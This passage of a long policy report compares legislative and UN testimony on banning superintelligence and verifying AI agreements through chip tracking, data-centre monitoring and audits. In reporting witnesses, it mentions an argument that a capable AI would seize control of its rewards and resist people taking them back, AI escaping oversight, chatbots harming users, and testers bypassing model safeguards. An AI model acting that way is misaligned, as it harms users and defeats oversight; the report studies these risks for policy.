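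Tegmark wanted Canada to treat AI companies like drug companies, which must show that a product does more good than harm before they may sell it. Of all the requests made to the committee, this one needs the least international coordination, because the company produces the evidence and a national regulator examines it. But Krueger had said in his opening statement that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). If so, a strict version of Tegmark's rule would keep the most powerful general-purpose systems off the market, which Tegmark would probably welcome.

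A rule about sales would not cover a model that a company builds and uses only internally. Tegmark also wanted to ban research in which AI builds better AI, and called this "easy to deal with" because the United States had already banned comparably risky research in biology. But AI companies do this research internally, and he did not say how a government would detect it.

Aguirre described two obstacles to domestic regulation. Nobody builds the capacity to evaluate and certify AI systems while no law requires it, and legislators find it daunting to write a law for so many different uses. He suggested starting with something small, such as tests for child safety, or a rule that developers must state what a system is for so that somebody can check whether it is fit for that purpose. A legislature could adopt such measures without waiting for the United States or China to act.

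At the end, Thériault asked how to begin negotiating an agreement that would stop rivals from defecting. The chair allowed ten seconds for each answer. Aguirre said that the United States and China would have to realise that superintelligence would take power away from them, and that they would hardly need inspectors if each were certain the other believed this.

### "Trust but verify" in the Senate and the industry committee

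Leahy testified before the Senate's transport and communications committee on 15 April 2026, by then as ControlAI's US director. He still wanted Canada to recognise the threat and negotiate a prohibition. His third request, previously a ban on Canadian soil, was now that the government monitor the development of superintelligence and plan for it.

Senator Duncan Wilson doubted that a prohibition could work because he thought companies would move to countries willing to take the risk. He compared the effort to squeezing Jell-O. According to the Senate committee's transcript, Leahy replied that he was campaigning for a "trust-but-verify regime". Countries would promise not to build superintelligence, enforce the promise within their borders, and use sanctions or other means against countries that did not comply. As a last resort, they would defend themselves as they would against weapons of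 mass destruction. Leahy did not explain how verification would work, and no senator asked him about it.

Leahy did not want Western countries to slow the construction of data centres, because he expected the industry would then move beyond their influence. This makes some sense for verification too, since inspectors are more likely to get into a data centre in Alberta than one in a hostile country. But continued construction would also keep increasing the amount of computing they have to watch.

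The other witness, the law professor Emily Laidlaw, took his warnings seriously. She thought there should be "no-go zones" for AI, because ordinary risk management assumes society can tolerate some errors. But she did not expect broad coordination among governments, and recommended working with like-minded countries whose laws share some basic features. That is easier to achieve than a global treaty, although it leaves out the countries Wilson was worried about. Senator Paula Simons declined to engage with Leahy. She said she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and put her questions to Laidlaw.

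Samuel Buteau testified for ControlAI before the House industry committee on 1 June 2026. He described a version of "trust but verify" in which countries would check each other's supercomputers and monitor the worldwide flow of powerful chips. He began with Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. He said Anthropic was still using it internally to develop the next generation of AI. If so, a regulator who examined only products on sale would have missed this.

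Kathy Borrelli, a Conservative, asked Buteau how lawmakers could make the definition of the forbidden capabilities precise and enforceable. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, he answered that a panel from the signatory countries would judge whether a system could quite likely compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Anything a developer could quickly or secretly turn into such a system would also be forbidden. In practice, he said, governments should intervene at the precursors, such as large data centres and AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Only countries inside the regime could have these, and only under supervision.

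This was the most complete outline that any nonprofit witness gave in Canada. Buteau also told the committee that today's AI and superintelligence lie on a continuum with no sharp boundary, so the panel would have to draw the line itself. Its members would include rivals, and the country they accused would surely dispute a finding of "quite likely". A mistaken finding could do serious harm, because Buteau wanted countries to stop a violator "at all costs", beginning with diplomatic pressure and moving on to economic sanctions. He warned that without such a regime China might use force to stop an American project. That is a good argument for verification, but a false alarm could carry the same danger, so inspectors would also need to be able to show that an innocent country had complied.

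Several witnesses at the same meeting asked for checks unrelated to superintelligence. Ewan Reid, who runs a company that puts AI on spacecraft, wanted AI companies, especially foreign ones, to give regulators their training data, their training logs and proof that sensitive Canadian data stays on servers in Canada. Copibec, a Quebec nonprofit that manages copyright, had used software to identify bots and found that some collected material from websites despite instructions not to. This was a small example of outsiders checking a company's conduct without its help. Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental impact of AI, asked for compulsory disclosure of energy use, which might also help an inspector judge how much computing a site does. But she also wanted Canada to replace each planned giant data centre with several smaller ones, perhaps in basements, so that cities could use the waste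 heat. If other countries did the same, the satellite monitoring ControlAI discussed would detect much less.

### The case against new AI laws

The privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain made the best case against the nonprofits' approach at the first hearing. He warned that newer, faster or heavier laws are not necessarily better.

Guilmain first argued that laws on copyright, liability, trademarks and data protection already apply to AI, and that Quebec requires organisations to be transparent about automated decisions. Legislators usually write such laws in neutral terms so that they can outlast a particular technology, and courts and regulators adapt them case by case. He wanted Parliament to look for gaps in these laws before adding to them. He also thought that giving good regulators more money might achieve more than passing another statute, and cited Quebec's privacy regulator, which had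 the skill to deal with AI but not the resources.

Guilmain thought a slow and steady approach was often wiser, like that of Quebec, which took five years to update its privacy law after the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. He contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Only a week before the hearing, the EU had proposed extending the Act's deadlines and lightening the burden on smaller businesses. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died before it became law. Its last version had at least 70 references to future regulations in about 20 pages, so a company reading it could not have known what it would have to do.

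To show what a heavy law can do, he imagined a CrossFit gym owner in the small Quebec town of Saint-Louis-du-Ha! Ha! who wants to use AI to give members feedback on their movements. He said the European rules could require the owner to assess compliance, write policies, keep records, arrange human oversight and report problems. He accepted that such duties make sense in some situations, but argued that they fall hardest on small businesses, which have no compliance department.

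Guilmain could not define superintelligence himself, and he gave other reasons for not defining it in law. He said Canadians had not managed to agree on what counted as a "high-impact" AI system, which is a much more modest idea. He also recalled that the Code of Civil Procedure had until recently contained provisions on fax machines. In five years, he said, the idea of superintelligence might still exist, but people would call it something else and the law would be stuck with the old word. He said he was concerned about the future, but he thought Parliament should first deal with the AI that exists, including its riskier uses in biometrics, employment and justice.

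Other lawyers supported parts of this. Carole Piovesan, who testified after Leahy and Alfour, preferred the British and Singaporean approaches, which rely on guidance and existing regulators. She wanted a strong Canadian AI safety institute and more testing in real conditions, because laboratory benchmarks do not show how a model behaves in actual use. When Sari suggested that her approach might not stop other countries from developing superintelligence, she agreed. Barry Sookman told the industry committee that special Canadian rules would delay the arrival of new technology, because Canada is a small market and contracts can stall while the parties argue over who bears the legal risk. But he thought caution was justified for increasingly autonomous frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe.

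Philippe Dufresne, the federal Privacy Commissioner, testified an hour after Aguirre, Krueger and Tegmark. His evidence both supports and qualifies Guilmain's view. Using existing law, he had investigated TikTok and got the company to agree to changes, and his office was checking that it made them. But he cannot order a company to do anything, so if TikTok had missed its deadline, he would have had to rely on persuasion. In a case against the genetic testing company 23andMe, he had worked with his British counterpart, who can issue orders. Dufresne also recommended compulsory privacy assessments for high-impact uses of data, whereas Guilmain had told the committee that most organisations could not cope with the assessments they already had to do.

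Guilmain's argument is convincing for the gym, and probably for most of the AI that Canadians use, but it is weaker for the danger that Bourgon described. The laws Guilmain listed mostly deal with how organisations in Canada treat customers, creators and personal data. They would give Canada no way to find out what a laboratory in California or Beijing was training, and nobody asked him about that. The two sides also disagree about timing. Five years is a reasonable period to reform a privacy law, but several of the nonprofit witnesses expected superintelligence within that time. If they are right, his slow and steady method would finish too late, but if Parliament acted on their forecast and it was wrong by decades, it would have rushed to legislate on something it did not understand.

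His objection about definitions has held up better. Leahy and Alfour partly avoided it by focusing on precursors, and a law could limit computing power without using the word "superintelligence". But someone would still have to decide which precursors matter and keep revising the limit as algorithms improve. In June, Borrelli asked essentially the same question Guilmain had asked in November, and Buteau offered a panel rather than a definition.

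### The witnesses compared

Aguirre and Krueger came closest to explaining how an inspector could tell a forbidden use of chips from a permitted one. They imagined chips that would report the type of work they were doing or block anything not on an approved list, but neither explained how a chip would identify the work it was running.

| Witness | Main request | What someone would have to check | How far the witness explained the checking |
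| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bourgon (MIRI) | International agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, and the capacity to enforce it | That no country is pushing the frontier | Named chips and data centres; gave no procedure |
| Leahy and Alfour (Conjecture) | Prohibition at home and abroad, with monitoring of precursors | Data centres, research programmes and automated AI research | Listed things to monitor; gave no thresholds |
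| Tessari L'Allié (AI Governance and Safety Canada) | Groundwork for a treaty | That every country is complying | Not explained |
| Miotti (ControlAI) | Canadian ban and an international coalition | What customers do in large data centres | Satellites, chip suppliers and disclosure by operators; did not say how operators would know |
| Adler (individual) | Verifiable agreements and independent auditors | Whether companies test for risks and use their safeguards | Clear on what companies should disclose; brief on checking between states |
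| Aguirre (Future of Life Institute) | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | How much chips are working, and on what | Security features in the chips; did not separate existing features from future ones |
| Krueger (individual) | Immediate international halt | That factories have stopped making advanced chips | Simple in principle; did not say how to account for existing chips |
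| Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) | Proof of safety before sale | The company's evidence about its product | Compared it to drug approval; did not cover AI used only inside a company |
| Leahy (ControlAI, in the Senate) | Negotiated prohibition, with monitoring and planning by Canada | That countries enforce the prohibition at home | Described sanctions but not inspections |
| Buteau (ControlAI) | Coalition whose members check each other | Supercomputers, chip flows and dangerous capabilities | Outlined a panel, supervised precursors and penalties; did not describe an inspection |
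| Guilmain (individual) | Use existing law and look for gaps before adding to it | Whether organisations in Canada obey the law | Existing regulators, with more resources; did not address foreign projects |

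## What have they told the UK Parliament and the US Congress?

Nonprofit witnesses before the UK Parliament mostly discussed how to check AI companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told a US House committee that the United States might reach an agreement with China on superintelligence if it could verify that China was complying. Both legislatures had first heard warnings about uncontrollable AI in 2023.

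### The first warnings, in 2023

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into AI on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Its first witnesses were two Oxford academics, Michael Osborne, now one of the leaders of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student. According to the committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), Cohen said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He compared the usual way of training AI to training a dog with treats. The dog behaves to get the treats until it finds the cupboard where they are kept. A bear trained the same way would probably just take them. Cohen thought that a sufficiently capable AI would seize control of its rewards and then stop people from taking it back.

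Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, asked Cohen whether regulators could at least check that a system behaved predictably. Cohen replied that a series of tests would not help much against a true catastrophe. He also doubted that inspectors could work out what a model was thinking by looking inside it. He wanted to regulate the design of the algorithm instead, and to forbid AI agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, while still allowing AI that only makes predictions.

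His rule doesn't require anyone to define intelligence, and a regulator could apply it before training begins. But the regulator would need to see the developer's code, which is far easier to hide than a data centre. Aaron Bell, another Conservative, said the rules would have to be global, and that even then people might not follow them. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone. If every country understood what the button did, he argued, none would race to press it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute later made much the same argument in Ottawa. The argument works only if everyone believes in the danger, and Metcalfe had just told Cohen that his scenario was unrealistic.

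In the United States, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums that autumn. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in the eighth, on 6 December 2023, which was about AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In his written statement he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and outlined what it would take to prevent this. The public can read his statement but not the senators' questions about it, because the discussions took place behind closed doors.

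### Who would audit the companies?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, with six members from each House, took oral evidence on AI from July 2025 to February 2026. At the first session the chair, Lord Alton, read out draft terms of reference. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, they covered the effects of AI on human rights, the protection that existing law provides, and a Council of Europe convention on AI that the UK has signed but not ratified. They did not mention limits on frontier AI or ways of checking on other countries. (The transcripts are uncorrected, so witnesses have not had a chance to fix any mistakes.)

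Some nonprofits' written submissions had a similar focus. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) called for the UK to speed up ratification. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommended treating AI like any other technology that has to comply with human rights law.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". According to the committee, he said very few rules cover how companies develop, host or sell AI outside safety-critical fields such as medicine. He wanted checks to begin with the developer because a bias in a large model spreads to every product that other businesses build on it, and those businesses cannot audit the model themselves. He also wanted developers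 to have to meet requirements before going to market, and the government to be able to remove unsafe products afterwards.

This resembles Max Tegmark's request in Canada that AI companies prove their products safe before selling them. But Birtwistle was mainly concerned with harms that researchers have already documented, such as discrimination in hiring. He said extreme risks were less well understood, though he thought it sensible to prepare for plausible ones. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster on the same panel, considered artificial general intelligence a distraction. He was more worried that today's chatbots can pass for people, and cited one that an American charity had set up for people with eating disorders. It had advised them to restrict calories and measure their body fat.

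Lord Sewell wondered whether the country should simply take some risks, saying few people would take their pills if they dwelt on the listed side effects. Birtwistle replied that people trust medicines because somebody has studied the risks and a professional weighs them for each patient. He added that clear rules can encourage people to use a technology. He said some police forces were nervous about facial recognition because the law left them to make decisions that belonged at national level. Lord Sewell answered that the Metropolitan Police had found it very useful at a carnival. Birtwistle said other forces were more doubtful in private, a claim the committee could not easily check.

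Rules for developers also require something to measure. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the same hearing that even technical experts did not know what made a good safety metric. Her team had tried to develop metrics for the cultural sensitivity of AI-generated images, but the cultural experts they consulted quickly objected that nobody could reduce it to a percentage or a ranking. An auditor might have the same trouble measuring some of the rights this committee was trying to protect, however much access the company gave.

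Iulian Serban of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, nevertheless called for independent audits at the January 2026 hearing, and said that the auditors should bring their own tools, data and benchmarks. Another witness, James Drayson, who runs the London AI company Locai Labs, said that his company had retrained a Chinese model to remove censorship and had cut its score on a censorship benchmark from 50% to 10%. Locai had written the benchmark itself, so although the result may well be right, a customer would have more reason to trust it if somebody else had chosen the questions, as Serban proposed. Drayson also supported an independent body with direct access to the training data of the big general-purpose models.

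Serban also told the committee about an engineer at a leading AI company who had warned his boss that the next model was failing its tests. The boss told him to ignore the problems and release it anyway. Serban did not name the engineer, the boss or the company, so the members could not verify the story. If it is true, an auditor who only confirmed that the company had run its tests would have missed both the failures and the order to ignore them, which is a good reason for the whistleblower protection Serban also asked for.

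Baroness Kennedy doubted that enough people understood AI well enough to audit it. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Serban was certain there were enough "to at least start on the large companies". That is plausible because only a few companies build the largest models, but it leaves out the many businesses that use them. Ravi Naik, a lawyer who had testified in July, worried that a regulator without enough expertise might assume a system works and defer to it. When Lord Murray asked what the penalties for breaches should be, Serban said he did not know, and Lord Alton asked the witnesses to follow up in writing.

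Lord Alton had begun that hearing by asking all three witnesses how their organisations were funded, which no member had asked Bourgon in Ottawa. Serban said LawZero received government grants and money from philanthropists in the United States, Canada and elsewhere. He also said its first product would be a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero therefore has some interest in rules that increase demand for guardrails, even though it is a nonprofit.

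The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. According to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could stop a company from deploying a risky AI system. He mentioned the legal conditions for automated decisions, and said that in most other areas regulators assess compliance after release. She told him that three regulators had appeared before the committee and that none had the power to say that people should not use a new AI product.

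Narayan's main answer was the AI Security Institute, which tests models from large developers before release and helps the developers reduce the risks. Bourgon had recommended the institute to Canadian members as an example. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, noted that the institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system in its December 2025 report. She asked whether the government would give the institute a basis in law. Narayan said that its access to unreleased models was already unparalleled and that he saw no reason to change its design. His answer makes sense while companies cooperate, but an institute without legal powers cannot require a company to give it access to a model, or stop the release of one that fails its tests.

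### A ban, and a way to recognise what it covers

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville testified about superintelligence to the human rights committee on 17 December 2025. He is an academic and did not appear for a nonprofit, but his request was close to ControlAI's. He wanted the UK to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat, ban its development at home and seek a worldwide ban. He said governments could reuse their methods for banning and monitoring chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

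Lord Murray asked how anyone could stop general superintelligence from being developed. Yampolskiy said that no single tool would be enough, and suggested looking at the training data. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, he thought that general superintelligence would need very diverse data, "basically, all the available data", whereas a system for biology might need only DNA sequences. An inspector could therefore tell the two kinds of research apart during training, without judging how intelligent the result would be.

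The test would work well for a company that claimed to be building a narrow scientific tool. It would be much less useful for telling a permitted chatbot from a forbidden superintelligence, because developers also train ordinary chatbots on very varied data. The inspector would also have to know that the company had disclosed all its training data, which is easy to copy and hide. Yampolskiy said that his measures were not a complete solution and would at best delay the problem.

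Mollick was more sceptical about superintelligence. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked both professors to rate their concern from one to ten, Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five, but asked the committee to listen to "the 11s" as well. He wanted a fast-moving policy or advisory body that stayed close to the latest models, because he thought people could not predict most harms. To show how quickly models were improving, he described an OpenAI study in which experts compared the work of AI models and professionals without knowing which was which. In the summer they had preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time. By December, he said, a newer model had passed 70%. A treaty that listed forbidden abilities could become outdated just as quickly.

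Sir Desmond had brought a book he had been sent unsolicited, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had never heard of Yudkowsky and had read only the introduction. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, so the institute's central argument came up at the hearing without a witness to present it. Sir Desmond asked whether people should build a bunker to prepare, and Yampolskiy told him that bunkers do not help against superintelligence.

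Lord Alton ended the session by comparing the task to the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of the world's ability to act together against a common threat, though he acknowledged that the parallel might not be perfect. The convention also has inspectors, but nobody asked Yampolskiy what inspectors would do in an AI company.

ControlAI has raised similar concerns in Westminster without testifying. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate in the Lords on whether advanced AI would stay controllable, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. According to Hansard (2026), his question cited a warning from the head of MI5 about future autonomous systems that might evade human control. ControlAI also advised on an amendment, supported by more than ten MPs, that would let ministers order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.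 This is a domestic version of Bourgon's off-switch, and it would be easier to check than a ban because officials could see whether a British data centre had shut down. They would still have to recognise the emergency in time, and they could not switch off a copy of the model running abroad.

Alex Sobel, a member of the human rights committee, went further in September 2026 and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government declined to support it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

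### A deal with China, if somebody can check it

On 25 June 2025, Beall testified before the US House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, began by accepting much of the committee's view. According to *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he wanted the United States to stop China from acquiring American technology, remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI and spread American systems around the world.

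Beall then told the members that the country was in two races, the familiar one for economic and military advantage and a race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". In his written statement (Beall, 2025), he argued that nobody could win the second race and that the superpowers might need a treaty, as they had needed to step back during the Cuban missile crisis. He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence and wrote that "maybe there could be a deal" if the two sides could put appropriate verification measures in place.

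The written statement is about a page long and does not say what those measures would be. Beall changed the order when he spoke, telling the members that there could be room for a discussion if "we can figure out appropriate verification measures", which makes verification a condition for talking as well as for signing. The written order is more practical because American experts can do much of the technical research alone, but they need to talk to China to settle what each country's inspectors may see in the other.

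Timing is another problem. Beall would consider the dialogue if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. If Harack and colleagues, the Oxford researchers, are right that verification still needs a few years of work, talks that began then would produce an agreement that nobody could yet check. Bourgon argues for building the off-switch early to avoid this.

Beall's other, more definite proposal was for Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of human control and use as weapons. He said legislators needed the data to make informed choices. Secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how well a model helps to design a virus could itself be dangerous. But Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American assurance based on results they could not see, so the programme could inform the United States about its own models without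 doing much to verify an agreement.

He also cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. He used the figure to argue for better protection of American technology, but it also matters for verification. If it is roughly right, a treaty that relied on counting chips would start with a large number already missing. Harack and colleagues estimate that the biggest models need tens of thousands of chips, so the smuggled chips would be enough for at least one such model if one organisation could gather them.

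The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, proposed a partial remedy in his Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips and make companies tell the government when they detected chips being diverted. Later, in Canada, David Krueger mentioned a similar feature as a possible way to enforce international limits, whereas Moolenaar wanted it to keep chips away from China. The technology might serve both purposes, but China would surely be suspicious of a device the United States had designed to enforce its own export controls. Verifying a chip's location also would not show what it is computing.

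Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, gave the committee the main argument against restraint. He warned that the United States could fail by listening to its fears and slowing down enough for China to overtake it, or by letting China take its innovations and data. These warnings are slightly in tension, because Mahnken described China as a fast follower whose system relies on other countries' inventions. If that is right, slower American progress would give China less to copy. But a follower that is already close behind might still get ahead, and without verification the United States might not find out until afterwards.

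Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic took a position between Mahnken's and Beall's. Clark (2025) argued in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right.

The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, was more alarmed. He showed a clip from *The Matrix* and a poster about an OpenAI scientist who had reportedly wanted to build a bunker before the company released human-level AI. He said no such system, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill that would require it to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. A court could examine whether a system had complied with particular laws. Alignment is much harder to establish, and Krishnamoorthi did not suggest in his opening remarks who would decide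 whether a system was aligned.

According to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, another member, the Republican Dusty Johnson, asked how to trade off speed against safety, and his colleague Zach Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Beall favoured "smart guardrails" now, and gave the example of nuclear power, which he said the country lacked largely because regulators had overreacted. This was a shrewd answer for a Republican audience because it presents modest regulation as a way to avoid the heavier regulation that might follow an accident.

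### Rights in London, rivalry in Washington?

At first sight, British and American witnesses had different concerns. The British mostly talked about regulators, discrimination and people's ability to challenge a decision, while the Americans talked about China. Other hearings in Washington fit this pattern. Matt Pottinger, in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee about myths that he thought were leading the country to lose. Alperovitch wrote that "we are in a race" in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), for the China committee's April 2026 hearing on China's "campaign to steal America's AI edge". Two months later Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, argued for export controls before the Senate Banking Committee. All three speakers came from nonprofit think tanks, so what legislators hear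 from "the nonprofits" about AI depends heavily on which ones a committee invites.

But the choice of committee explains much of this, because witnesses tend to address the committee's subject, whether that is human rights or China. When a House commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation in May 2025, Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, complained on behalf of the free-market R Street Institute that American innovators were "getting squeezed". Yet at the hearing held by the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Krishnamoorthi used part of his opening statement to describe a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, an example that would also have suited the human rights committee.

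International rivalry also came up in London. In 2023 Osborne told the science committee that the United States and China were in "a massive AI arms race", and that he meant this literally because AI has military uses. Serban told the human rights committee that companies were neglecting safety because of a belief that whoever gets the technology first will dominate every other country. In February 2026 Lord Rook asked the minister, Narayan, whether the UK was tying itself too closely to the United States. Narayan replied that he had recently met his Australian, French and Norwegian counterparts and the Indian government. Executives from Meta and Microsoft also gave evidence that day. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that technology executives considered international regulation essential for the safety of advanced AI.

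The witnesses differed more clearly in whom they wanted to check than in what concerned them, so the transcripts do not support a simple division between British concern for rights and American concern about China. Serban and Birtwistle wanted to examine companies that a British regulator could in principle reach if Parliament gave it the powers and staff, while Beall wanted assurance about Chinese laboratories that no American regulator can enter.

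## How do nonprofit researchers reach UN advisory bodies, and what did those bodies adopt?

UN expert bodies rarely question witnesses in public. Nonprofit researchers usually reach them by becoming members, joining an expert roundtable, reviewing a draft or answering an open consultation. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, joined a roundtable for the Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief on verifying frontier AI. The Board adopted much of what researchers had written about checking computing power, but did not endorse the halt to AI development that MIRI wants the checks for.

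Both China and the United States belong to the UN, which makes it attractive to anyone who, like Mark Beall, wants assurance about Chinese laboratories. But its advisory bodies have no power to inspect anything, and most have dealt with verification only in passing.

### The bodies and who can contribute

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2020, and it began work in October 2023. Its job was to recommend how countries should govern AI internationally. Members served in a personal capacity, so someone from a nonprofit could sit on it but not represent the nonprofit. The body also held consultations, organised "deep dives" into particular subjects and ran a survey about risks.

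The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Its recommendations therefore focused more on participation than verification, and included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help countries that lack AI capacity. The body's members considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one. They thought that if the risks became more serious, states might need an institution with powers to monitor and verify.

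Guterres set up the Scientific Advisory Board in 2023 to advise him on advances in science and technology. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, is a member, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Other researchers can contribute when the Board invites them to a roundtable or asks them to review a draft.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two more bodies in a single resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Panel assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, but does not recommend policies. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The members come from 37 countries, with two each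 from the United States and China. Bengio, who founded a safety nonprofit, chairs the Panel jointly with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, but he too serves in a personal capacity.

Outsiders could also try to influence the Panel's design while diplomats were drafting the resolution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the Panel time its annual report to coincide with the Dialogue and let working groups publish extra reports on urgent subjects. The Panel released its first report five days before the Dialogue opened and plans to publish thematic briefs. But the draft resolution already had the Panel presenting its findings to the Dialogue, and the High-level Advisory Body had proposed ad hoc reports a year earlier, so these similarities don't show that the Oxford researchers persuaded anyone.

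The Dialogue is much easier to approach. It is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss subjects such as safety, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. Consultations for the first session began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

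The consultation form gave respondents little room for technical argument. Two civil society groups, CCG and GNI (2026), had at most 300 words, about the length of Malo Bourgon's answer on the "off-switch" in Ottawa, to explain which themes they had chosen and why.

Organisations could also apply to co-chair a session or speak at one. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended in Geneva, from 163 national delegations and over 1,000 other organisations. At the session on safe AI, the chairs alternated between governments and other speakers, and the microphone switched off when a speaker's time ran out. Needing a visa could make it harder to take part. One man read a statement for Geetha Raju of an Indian research centre and explained that she had been unable to get a visa at such short notice.

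### Who helped with the brief

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published its brief *Verification of Frontier AI Models* on 13 June 2025, according to the brief's web page. The brief is six pages long, and two of those pages are mostly references. The Board thanked two reviewers, David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, and 15 participants in an expert roundtable, including Dalrymple. It listed their names but not their affiliations.

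Dalrymple and Ammann both worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. The roundtable's participants were more varied.

| Participant | Affiliation or field at about that time |
| --- | --- |
| Rajeev Alur | University of Pennsylvania; mathematical methods for proving that software is correct |
| Mauricio Baker | RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States |
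| Miles Brundage | Independent policy researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| Maral Dadvar | Data scientist who has studied the detection of cyberbullying |
| David Dalrymple | ARIA |
| Kapal Dev | Munster Technological University, Ireland |
| Carina Geldhauser | Mathematician |
| Benjamin Harack | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Sébastien Marcel | Idiap Research Institute, Switzerland; security of biometric systems |
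| Neema Mduma | Nelson Mandela African Institution of Science and Technology, Tanzania |
| Rita Orji | Dalhousie University, Canada; later a member of the Scientific Panel |
| Anderson Rocha | University of Campinas, Brazil; digital forensics |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley |
| Aaron Scher | MIRI |
| Robert Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Scher was the only participant from an organisation that calls for a halt to AI development. A third of the participants (Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager) specialised in how countries could verify rules about AI, and all of these except Baker co-wrote the long study by Harack and colleagues. That overlap is understandable in such a small field, but it makes agreement among them weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached their views separately. The other participants included experts on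 software, biometrics and digital forensics, who know a good deal about how people forge evidence.

The Board published only its conclusions and the list of names, so the public cannot tell who said what, which objections the participants raised or how the Board dealt with them. The Canadian transcripts, by contrast, show Anthony Aguirre making a claim and Luc Thériault asking about it. However, a roundtable lets researchers discuss technical points without fitting them into five minutes.

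### What the Board concluded

The UN Scientific Advisory Board presented verification as a way to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, because countries that could check each other's claims about AI would have less reason to assume the worst. It also thought verification might make countries more willing to share AI technology. The claims could be about training, safety tests, evaluation results, the use of a finished model or the amount of computing behind it. The checks would have to protect security and trade secrets.

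The Board acknowledged that even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models, because nobody can yet reliably interpret what happens inside them. It thought other things could be verified now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has and where, how the developer divides it between training and inference, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures.

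The Board described four routes to verification. People can carry out audits, if they have access and some trust. Software can keep records that are hard to falsify. Hardware can attest to what a developer is doing. Laws can protect employees who confirm or contradict their employer's claims. The Board noted that the EU, the United States and China already had rules or initiatives involving audits and developer reports, but it did not think a developer's own reports could replace outside checks.

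Most of the brief is about compute, which the Board considered one of the most promising places to start, for five reasons:

- Frontier AI needs it. The amount used for training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- Large installations are easier to detect than data or algorithms.
- Governments can restrict access to chips, which would let them enforce a rule as well as check it.
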